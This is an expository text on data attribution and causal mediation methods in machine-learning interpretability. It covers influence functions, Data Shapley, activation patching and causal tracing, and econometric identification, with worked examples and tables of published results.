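Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the idea to machine learning. A model's loss on an example measures how wrong its output is, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over n training examples. Koh and Liang estimated how removing a training example z would change the loss on a test example:

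change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It has one entry per parameter and shows how strongly the example pulls on each. An example that the model already fits well has a small gradient and little influence.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures curvature. Multiplying by its inverse turns the pull into a movement. Parameters move a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and very little where the other examples hold them in place.
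- ∇L(z_test) is the gradient on the test example, which turns the movement into a change in test loss.

A positive result means that removing the example would make the test prediction worse, so the example helped. The mean is the special case where the loss is ½(x − θ)². The best θ is then 4, the gradient for the 10 is −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the predicted movement is −6/4 = −1.5, as before.

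The derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. There the training examples' gradients sum to zero, so if the parameters change after an example is removed, the removal caused the change. Retraining from any starting point leads to the same parameters, so "the model trained without z" refers to one model. The loss also curves upward in every direction, so H has an inverse. Neural networks don't satisfy these assumptions, because their losses have many minima and many flat directions, and engineers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum.

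Koh and Liang dealt with this by damping, which adds a small number λ to the diagonal of H so that it has an inverse. They tested the damped formula on a network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential examples, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. However, they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters instead of starting again.

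The method can also reveal problems that are hard to find by inspecting the model. Koh and Liang took records of about 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 children who had not been readmitted to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and a regression model trained on these records to predict readmission was wrong about many children in the test set. The cause was hard to see from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the feature for being a child. But for the wrong prediction about one child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

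### A different question from retraining

The good results did not extend to large networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with the results of retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for ResNet-50, a deep image classifier. They were highly imprecise on ImageNet, a large image collection. Accuracy also depended on the network's depth and width, the choice of test example, and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

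Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three differences between what the formula estimates and what retraining measures:

- Starting point: retraining from scratch begins with untrained parameters, while the formula describes a small move from the trained ones. In a network with many minima, the two can end in different places.
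- Damping: adding λ has the same effect as penalising any move away from the trained parameters.
- Unfinished training: if the original run stopped early, part of the change after retraining comes from training for longer and has nothing to do with the missing example.

The straight-line approximation and the approximate inversion of H also add errors, but these were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks.

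Bae and colleagues then wrote down the quantity that the formula does approximate, and named it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(average divergence from the old predictions) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ denotes the trained parameters, and the divergence, which is built from the loss function, measures how far the network's outputs on the training data have moved. In words, the network gets worse at z while its other predictions and its parameters stay close to where they were.

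Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three ground truths for five networks trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the correlations for the change in test loss.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from trained parameters | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
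| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each experiment removed only 20 examples, one at a time, so the retraining correlations are rough. The perceptron's correlation, for example, is −0.55, but its rank correlation is 0.01. The gap between the last column and the other two is still large in every row.

The import therefore changed what influence functions estimate. Koh and Liang wanted to estimate how a model's predictions would change if a training example were removed, but the damped formula, applied to a network that had not finished training, estimated a different quantity. Nobody named that quantity for five years, and researchers treated the mismatch as a failure of the estimator.

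Bae and colleagues argue that many uses don't need exact retraining. Their argument is convincing when the goal is to find mislabelled examples, since a person can check whatever the method flags. It is less convincing in a copyright dispute over whether a model would still reproduce a passage if its developer had left out a certain book, because that is a question about retraining. It is also risky to judge an estimator against a quantity chosen because the estimator approximates it well. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), for example, uses the PBRF as its standard of accuracy, so a good score by that standard is weak evidence about what retraining would do.

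### Approximations for large language models

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a large network it is too big to store, let alone invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues addressed this in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which estimates the PBRF. They replaced the Hessian with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. This related measure of curvature is never negative for the usual loss functions, so it always has an inverse once λ is added.

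They also treated each layer separately and compressed its curvature matrix with a method called EK-FAC. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. The gradient for these weights is a product of two shorter lists, the layer's input activations and the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC builds a matrix of about 17 million entries from each list and combines the inverses of the two matrices. It then re-estimates the curvature along the directions that the two matrices define.

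Researchers have since run attribution on much larger models, but retraining a model with 70 billion parameters hundreds of times to check the results is impractical. *LoRIF* (2026) used another language model to rate the relevance of the top-ranked training example for each of 1,000 queries. On a 70-billion-parameter model, its method received an average rating of 2.91 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 2.24 for an earlier method. These ratings are a weak substitute for retraining because a training example can be relevant without having influenced the output.

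### How well current methods predict retraining

On smaller models, researchers use the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They retrain the model many times, leaving out a different random subset of the training data each time, and record the loss on a test example. They also predict each result by adding up the attribution scores of the individual examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, so 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

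Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, tested four methods against 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small language model that they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia text:

| Method | How it estimates influence | LDS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Uses gradients and curvature at the end of training | 0.257 |
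| TrackStar | Does the same with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives every training example an adjustable weight, like the w in the example of the mean, and applies the chain rule backwards through each training step to get the exact slope at w = 1. This method needs no Hessian inverse and works even when the loss has many minima. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random sets of 1% of the training data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, where earlier methods scored around 0.25. It scored 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, where earlier methods did no better than chance.

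These results suggest that Hampel's straight-line approximation works well in neural networks when little training data is removed, and that the main source of error was the shortcut for calculating the slope. The approximation gets worse as more data is removed, and MAGIC's scores were lower when 20% of the examples were missing.

MAGIC changes the estimand again. Two training runs on the same data give different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Ilyas and Engstrom fix this randomness and predict what the same run would have produced without certain examples. Earlier methods were designed to estimate the average result of many new runs. Averaging MAGIC's predictions over several runs would also estimate that average.

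Tracing one test prediction takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The method also works only if training responds smoothly to changes in the weights, so the standard training procedure often has to be adjusted. It requires access to the training run, so outsiders who download a finished model can use it only for their own fine-tuning. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation for large sets of predictions by running the backward calculation on a few well-chosen combinations of them.

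Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to look for hazardous biological knowledge in the fine-tuning data of a seven-billion-parameter model. Filtering out the 10% of tokens with the highest scores raised the model's loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

Randomness in training also makes the older methods look worse than they are. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) found that on one standard image task, retraining on the same subset produced 3.43 times as much variance in the output as changing the subset did. A method that perfectly predicted the average output for each subset would have a correlation of only 1/√4.43, or about 0.48, with the outputs of single retrained models. Averaging five runs per subset raises the maximum correlation to only about 0.77.

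Vary and colleagues remove this bias with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 for correlations between imperfect measurements. The formula needs as few as two runs per subset. But noise explains only part of the poor scores. On a GPT-2 task with much less noise, EK-FAC averaged over ten models reached an LDS of 0.464 when scored against five-run averages.

### Finding the documents behind a fact

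A more direct test is to teach a model invented facts and see whether attribution finds the documents that contain them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on facts such as the output of a made-up function. With one document per fact, EK-FAC found the right document 70% of the time, and TRAK, which uses compressed gradients, found it about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, EK-FAC found 45% of them and TRAK less than 10%. BM25, an ordinary keyword search, did well throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive names.

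Yu and colleagues attribute much of this to the loss function. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p. For a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence, this factor shrinks the gradient to 1% of what it would otherwise be, and the model is often confident about the tokens that state a well-learned fact. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. With these changes, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

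The change to the loss also helped in a retraining test on a separate set of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced the retrained model's accuracy by 8% with the original loss and by 40% with the new one. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the reduction from 30% to 46%. However, *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that no single method was best on all three tasks it tested: data selection, toxicity filtering and factual attribution.

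### Data Shapley

If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from them. A rule for paying the documents' owners therefore can't rely on removing one document at a time. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) and *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) propose using the Shapley value instead, with training examples as the players. A coalition's payoff is the performance of a model trained on only those examples. A developer can remove a player by training without that example, whereas it is unclear what it means to remove one of a model's inputs.

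Shapley values can divide credit among training data exactly, but they can mispredict the effect of removing data. Quirke and colleagues' statement that they would in principle solve data attribution exactly is therefore true only of dividing credit. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The model succeeds, with a payoff of 1, if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry each group's Shapley value is ¼, yet removing any single group does no harm. Removing groups 1 and 3 is also harmless, while removing 1 and 2 makes the model fail. Adding up the scores predicts a loss of ½ for both pairs. No set of individual scores can capture such joint effects, and the LDS tests only predictions made by adding scores.

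Training on all 2ⁿ subsets is infeasible, so Ghorbani and Zou average over a random sample of arrival orders. Later examples usually add less, so within each order the procedure stops once the gains become negligible and assigns the remaining examples zero for that order. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. The procedure still requires training too many models to be used on large networks.

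*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) avoids retraining by treating each update of the parameters as a separate game. The payoff for a set of training examples is how much the update would have reduced the loss on a validation set (examples kept out of training) if only those training examples had contributed to it. An example's value is the sum of its shares over all the updates, and these values add up to the total reduction in loss. For small updates, the examples' effects on the loss add together, so each example's share is its own effect and Shapley's averaging over orders makes no difference.

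The version that needs less compute measures an example's contribution to one training run, while the original concerns what the training procedure would produce from different datasets. The developer must also choose the validation data before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out, so someone who discovers a harmful output after release cannot use values from the original run to trace it.

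## Causal mediation analysis: finding the parts of a network that carry an effect

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, called a mediator, and the part that does not. Psychologists and epidemiologists developed it to study how treatments and circumstances affect people. AI researchers use it to find the attention heads, neurons or layers that carry information from a prompt to a model's answer.

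### Three regressions in social psychology

Crowding can make people worse at a task. One explanation is that crowding reduces their sense of control, and that this loss of control hurts their performance. Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*, set out a test for such explanations that became the usual one in psychology. It consists of three regressions, shown here without intercepts and error terms:

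1. The mediator on the cause: M = aX
2. The outcome on the cause: Y = cX
3. The outcome on both: Y = c′X + bM

The data support mediation if a, b and c all differ reliably from zero and c′ is smaller than c. Suppose crowding lowers people's test scores by 10 points and their sense of control by 2 units. Among people in equally crowded rooms, scores fall by 3 points for each unit of control lost. The indirect effect is 2 × 3 = 6 points, and the direct effect, c′, is 4. In linear regressions like these, these two effects always add up to the total effect.

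Baron and Kenny mainly wanted to distinguish mediators from moderators, which change the strength or direction of an effect. They cite an experiment by Glass and Singer in which noise harmed performance only when the noise was unpredictable. Predictability is a moderator here because it determines when noise does harm but does not explain how.

The test assumes that researchers measure the mediator without error and that the outcome does not affect it. Neither assumption is safe in psychology. A questionnaire measures a sense of control imperfectly, which tends to make the mediator look less important than it is. Noticing that they are doing badly may also make people feel less in control.

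### Effects defined by counterfactuals

Even if a lottery assigned people to crowded rooms, the experimenter would control only the crowding, not people's sense of control. If calm people both feel more in control and perform better, the third regression's estimate of the mediator's effect will include part of the effect of temperament. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that adjusting for an intermediate variable can bias the estimate of a direct effect, and that separating direct from indirect effects requires special assumptions even when the exposure is randomised.

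Outside linear models, researchers also lacked a good definition of an indirect effect. They could define a direct effect by holding the mediator constant, but they could not isolate the indirect effect by holding any variable constant. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), the computer scientist Judea Pearl found a way to define one, which he illustrated with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease.

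Let x mean taking the drug and x* mean not taking it. M(x) is the amount of aspirin a patient would take with the drug, and M(x*) the amount without it. Y(x, m) is the patient's outcome with the drug and an amount m of aspirin. Three differences then describe the drug's effects:

- Total effect: Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)). The patient takes the drug, along with however much aspirin that leads to.
- Natural direct effect: Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*)). The patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as without it.
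- Natural indirect effect: Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)). The patient does not take the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led to.

Studies of people estimate the averages of these differences over a population. The effects are called "natural" to distinguish them from controlled effects, for which the researcher gives everyone the same dose of aspirin. If a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for them only in combination with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero because they would take no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero.

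Y(x*, M(x)) combines two situations that no patient can be in at once. To observe it, a researcher would have to see how much aspirin a patient takes while on the drug, return the patient to exactly their condition before taking the drug, and then give them that amount of aspirin without the drug.

Political scientists worked out which assumptions could replace this impossible experiment. In *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) proved that data determine the average indirect effect under a condition called sequential ignorability. Roughly, the treatment must be as good as random among people with the same recorded background, and the mediator must be as good as random among people who also had the same treatment. The second requirement is often too strong, so they also showed how to calculate how much a hidden common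 cause of the mediator and outcome could change the result.

In *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (2011), Imai, Keele and colleagues warned that randomising both the treatment and the mediator is not enough to measure the effect that passes through the mediator. If a drug leads patients to take aspirin, randomly assigning their aspirin doses shows what each dose does, but not how much aspirin each patient would have taken because of the drug.

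### Why the two effects need not add up

The same definitions apply to a neural network if the prompt takes the place of the drug and an attention head takes the place of the aspirin. Suppose a researcher runs a model on a base prompt and a changed prompt, and also makes two mixed runs in which the head and the rest of the network see different prompts. The output measure comes out as follows:

| | Head has its base value | Head has its changed value |
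| --- | --- | --- |
| Rest of the network on the base prompt | 2 | 5 |
| Rest of the network on the changed prompt | 6 | 10 |

The total effect is 10 − 2 = 8. The natural indirect effect through the head is 5 − 2 = 3, and the natural direct effect is 6 − 2 = 4. These add up to 7.

The missing 1 comes from an interaction between the head and the rest of the network. Changing the head adds 3 to the output when the rest runs on the base prompt, but 4 when the rest runs on the changed prompt. Both natural effects are measured from the base run, so neither includes the extra 1, which appears only when both parts change together. In Baron and Kenny's terms, the head is a mediator, and the rest of the network moderates its effect.

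Pearl proved that, with or without interactions, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change returns the rest of the network to the base prompt while the head keeps its changed value. The output falls from 10 to 5, an effect of −5, so the total effect is 3 − (−5) = 8. In a linear model, the forward and reverse effects are equal and opposite, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The Shapley value would instead split the interaction equally, giving 3.5 to the head and 4.5 to everything else.

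### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought the method to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020). They wanted to find which parts of a model produce a biased prediction, something probes cannot show.

Vig and colleagues mainly studied five versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. For one set of experiments, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that". They measured the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. In their worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio is about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional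 change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but replaced the neuron's value with the one from the "man" run. A neuron here is one entry of the vector at the profession's position, in any layer.

The researchers studied attention heads with longer sentences from two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender. One example begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and continues with either "was caring", which suggests that "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming", which suggests that "she" is the farmer. The researchers replaced "she" with "he" and measured how the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities changed. They then kept "she" and gave one head the attention weights it had in the "he" run.

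The total effects were:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Winobias | Professions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 distil | 82 | 0.12 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 0.25 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 0.77 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 0.75 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 1.05 | 225.2 |
| GPT-2 small with random weights | 117 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

The last row shows that the effects come from training, not from the network's design. On Winobias, larger models tended to show larger effects. These figures exclude sentences with negative or very small total effects, leaving 87 of 160 sentences for GPT-2 small. Without that filter, that model's total effect falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

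Changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as changing all of them. The first six heads that the search picked were in layers 4 and 5 of the model's 12. The effect was not similarly concentrated in the network with random weights. Many of the other 134 heads in GPT-2 small also influence the result, but they reduce the effect and partly cancel what others add.

Changing 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and 57% of those neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. This small share is not very surprising, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word. The replacement must therefore reproduce the total effect, and the embedding makes up only about 8% of the neurons in GPT-2 small. The finding for heads is better evidence that a few parts of the network carry the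 effect.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a longer version of the paper, compares the effects of changing components separately and together. The individual heads' effects summed to within about 11% of the effect of changing all the heads together. In GPT-2 small, the individual neurons' effects summed to 4.0, compared with 112.3 for the joint change. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another. Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of scale, because effects that add up in a model's scores multiply in a ratio of probabilities. Ten neurons that each double the ratio have separate effects of 1, which sum to 10, but together they multiply the ratio by 1,024, which is an effect of 1,023.

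For the most important heads, the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which Vig and colleagues found surprising because the model is nonlinear. The main patterns for heads also appeared in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict the next word. Results for BERT and its relatives, which fill in blanks, were mixed and depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

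### What is easier in a network than in people

Because researchers can run the same prompt as often as they like, they can also carry out the mixed run that Pearl's definition requires. It takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the changed prompt and save the head's activation.
2. Run the model on the base prompt and record the output.
3. Run the base prompt again, overwrite the head with the saved activation, and let every later layer compute as usual.

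The difference between the outputs in steps 3 and 2 is the natural indirect effect for that prompt. The researcher sets the mediator, so there is no need to assume sequential ignorability. Baron and Kenny's two assumptions also hold, because software reads an activation exactly and the network computes its output after the head, so the output cannot affect the head. The remaining assumptions concern what the intervention means, such as that a network with one overwritten part still works normally.

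Psychologists do have the advantage of usually starting with a mediator that already means something, such as a sense of control, while an attention head is identified only by a number. Indirect effects don't show a head's function, so Vig and colleagues had to look at attention patterns to guess what their top heads did. One attended to the person who fitted the stereotype, another to the words just after that person, and a third to the other person.

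### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues made the method widely known in 2022 with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which looked for the places where a model keeps facts. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes their procedure, causal tracing, as an application of mediation analysis with three runs:

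1. Clean run: give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", save its activations and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Corrupted run: add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which lowers that probability.
3. Restored run: keep the noise, but put one activation back to its clean value.

The fall in probability from the first run to the second is the total effect. The recovery from the second to the third is the indirect effect through the restored activation. Meng and colleagues repeated the third run for different layers and positions, and found that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers had large effects at the last token of the subject. They took this as evidence that these blocks store facts. They then built an editing method, ROME, that changes the weights of one such block so that the model gives a new answer.

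Peter Hase and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by editing facts at different layers and checking whether edits worked better where causal tracing had found a larger effect. When they replaced one fact with another, tracing gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit, and edits could succeed at layers far from where tracing located the fact. They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. Success was related to the tracing results in only one variant, and even there the choice of layer predicted success far better.

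Causal tracing may still calculate indirect effects correctly despite this result. It measures the effect of restoring an activation in one prompt, whereas an edit changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. Information about the Space Needle passes through many layers, and an edit at any of them might override it. Indirect effects and editing success can therefore rank layers differently. The mistake was to treat a large indirect effect as proof of where a fact is stored, which is another mismatch between an estimand and a claim.

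Phillip Guo and colleagues later defended one kind of localisation in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). They distinguished identifying a mechanism, in their case the parts of a network that look up a fact, from looking for parts with a large effect on the output. Edits confined to the lookup parts held up better when the researchers rephrased the question or tried to make the model relearn the old fact.

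In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch optimised edits at randomly chosen places in a model and found that these could work as well as adjusting the whole model. If so, a successful edit is little evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. Guo and colleagues' results are more informative because they compare edits at different places and test how durable the edits are.

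### One family of procedures, several names

Interpretability researchers now usually call the procedure activation patching. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), for example, uses the term as a synonym for causal mediation analysis and relies on the method for its causal evidence. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) also list causal tracing and interchange intervention as names for it. Under each name, the procedure involves replacing an activation from one run with its value from another.

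The names hide a choice that changes the answer. A researcher can start from the corrupted run and restore a part (denoising), or start from the clean run and corrupt a part (noising). If the base prompt in the earlier example is the corrupted one, the procedures correspond to these quantities:

| Procedure | What the researcher does | Quantity | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denoising, including causal tracing | Puts the head's clean value into the corrupted run | Pearl's natural indirect effect | 5 − 2 = 3 |
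| Noising | Puts the head's corrupted value into the clean run | Natural indirect effect plus interaction | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Path patching | Changes only what a chosen later part receives from the head | Path-specific effect | Needs further runs |

Terminology from epidemiology adds to the confusion. Pearl, like Vig and colleagues, calls the 3 the natural indirect effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow a convention from Robins and Greenland, in which the 3 is the "pure" indirect effect and the 4 is the natural one. Replacing a head's activation with its average over many prompts, another common procedure, gives neither quantity, because no single prompt produces that average.

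Path patching measures the effect that travels along one route through a network. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later part that receives it, while path patching gives the changed output to only one of those parts and the old output to the others. Pearl defined such path-specific effects in 2001, for cases where a cause acts through Z and then W but Z also affects the outcome directly. He noted that ordinary data cannot determine this effect even when there are no hidden common causes. Researchers can measure it in a network with only a few extra runs because they can choose what each part receives.

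### Measuring the interactions

Vaidvanathan and colleagues asked how often the choice between noising and denoising matters. They scored every attention head both ways on several tasks and compared the rankings. When prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.60 on a gender-bias task from Vig and colleagues' study, and 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

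They also derived a formula that explains the pattern:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is how much the head's output changes between the two prompts, and δ_B is how much the signals that bypass the head change. H̄ is the average curvature of the output measure as a function of these changes. The interaction disappears if either change is zero or if the later layers respond linearly. Vig and colleagues changed only "she" to "he". This kept both changes small, which probably explains why their direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect.

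The indirect object identification task shows what each procedure can miss. Wang and colleagues had earlier identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task in GPT-2 small by disabling heads in groups as well as individually. Restoring one of the heads that copy the right name into the answer has an effect of 2.58 in a corrupted run, the largest of any head. Corrupting the same head in a clean run lowers the output measure by only 0.29. The difference is a negative interaction, meaning the head adds much less when the rest of the network already has the clean prompt.

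Nine other heads in the circuit, which help the model detect that a name occurs twice, show the opposite pattern. Noising ranks all nine among the top 26 heads, while denoising ranks only one of them there. No name occurs twice in the corrupted prompts, so restoring one of these heads alone recovers little of the information that later heads use. A researcher who used only one procedure would therefore miss part of a circuit that other evidence supports.

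Groups of heads also interact. Disabling the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the right name's score relative to the wrong name's by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled.

Researchers also have to choose what to count as a mediator, such as neurons, attention heads, whole layers or the features of sparse autoencoders. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in *Computational Linguistics* in February 2026, organises interpretability research around this choice. A different unit can make the parts easier to name, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that it will not reliably remove the interactions between them. The only methods guaranteed to account for every interaction search through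 combinations of parts, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone have 2¹⁴⁴ combinations.

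## Identification: when an intervention inside a network supports a causal claim

Researchers can measure an effect inside a network exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, as some did when they used causal tracing to decide where a model stores facts. To guard against such errors, economists are expected to state the assumptions under which a causal claim follows from the data. In May 2026, Lin and Liu proposed the same norm for interpretability research.

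### The norm in econometrics

The works Lin and Liu cite include Trygve Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) and a 1996 article by Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin. Haavelmo argued that economists cannot test a theory against data until they state a probability model of how the data arose. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin listed the assumptions behind instrumental variables, a widely used method, and used it to study whether military service in the Vietnam era raised men's later risk of death.

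Men who served differed in many ways from men who did not, so a direct comparison would mislead. But the United States ran a draft lottery that gave each man a random number based on his birthday. Suppose an unlucky number raises the share of men who serve by 15 percentage points and the share who later die by 0.15 points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.01, so service raises the risk of death by one percentage point. This is the average effect on men who served because of their number, provided that:

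- the lottery was random;
- no man's number or service affected another man's risk;
- an unlucky number led some men to serve, and led nobody to avoid service he would otherwise have done;
- the number affected the risk of death only through service.

Economists call the last condition the exclusion restriction. It fails if some men stayed in college to avoid the draft and lived longer because of their education. Researchers cannot rule this out from the lottery data, so Angrist, Imbens and Rubin also showed how to calculate how much the estimate would change if the condition failed. Critics can then debate college deferments instead of whether the method works.

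### What full access to a network settles

An interpretability researcher knows every connection in the network and can set any activation, so the effect of a specified intervention on a specified set of prompts has one correct value, which the researcher can compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives mediation effects as an example of a quantity that full access identifies. It adds that a large effect from one part of the network does not establish that the mechanism is located there, because other mechanisms could produce the same measurements.

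Lin and Liu put the point as "Validation is not identification." A good validation score shows that an explanation fits the network, but rival explanations may fit equally well. They list what each method has to assume before its usual evidence supports a causal claim:

| Method | Usual evidence | What the causal claim assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The chosen parts carry the whole effect, the patch does not open a route that normally lies unused, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest |
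| Sparse autoencoders | Changing a feature changes behaviour | The dictionary matches the model's own units, its features cannot be split further, each stands for one concept, and none that matter are missing |
| Causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler algorithm) | Swapping matched activations has the effects the algorithm predicts | The match survives interventions and reflects the network's computation, not an accident of the search |
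| Probing with ablation (disabling what a probe found) | The ablation changes behaviour | The information sits in a few neurons or directions, the ablation removes all of it, and the change in behaviour reflects the concept in question |

### Backup pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a small example in which the first assumption about patching fails. A network's input is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A researcher tests a candidate circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output stays correct. A alone, B alone and the pair all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Disabling only A doesn't change the output, which could suggest that A does nothing.

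Another intervention distinguishes between the candidate circuits. When the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B would output 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit containing both fits all the results.

Large language models show similar redundancy. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described a "hydra effect", in which disabling an apparently important component can leave behaviour unchanged because other components compensate. Some of these other components stay inactive until the damage occurs. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways.

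Joshi and colleagues conclude that patching can show that a part is sufficient to change the output without showing that the model needs it. As a partial remedy, they endorse running both denoising, which tests sufficiency, and noising, which tests necessity.

### Patches that open a dormant route

A patch can also produce the expected answer by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace only part of an activation. Many researchers think networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, so they patch along one direction, v, and leave the rest of the vector alone:

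patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

Here b is the activation on the prompt under study, a is the activation on the other prompt, and v has length one.

Suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on later parts of the network. The second can change the answer but is zero on both prompts. Let the activations on the two prompts be a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). Patching the whole activation replaces b with a and leaves the answer unchanged. Patching only along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, turns b into (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second coordinate now has a value it has on neither prompt, and the answer changes. The patch has used a difference that doesn't affect the answer to activate a dormant direction, which can make v look as if it encodes the concept.

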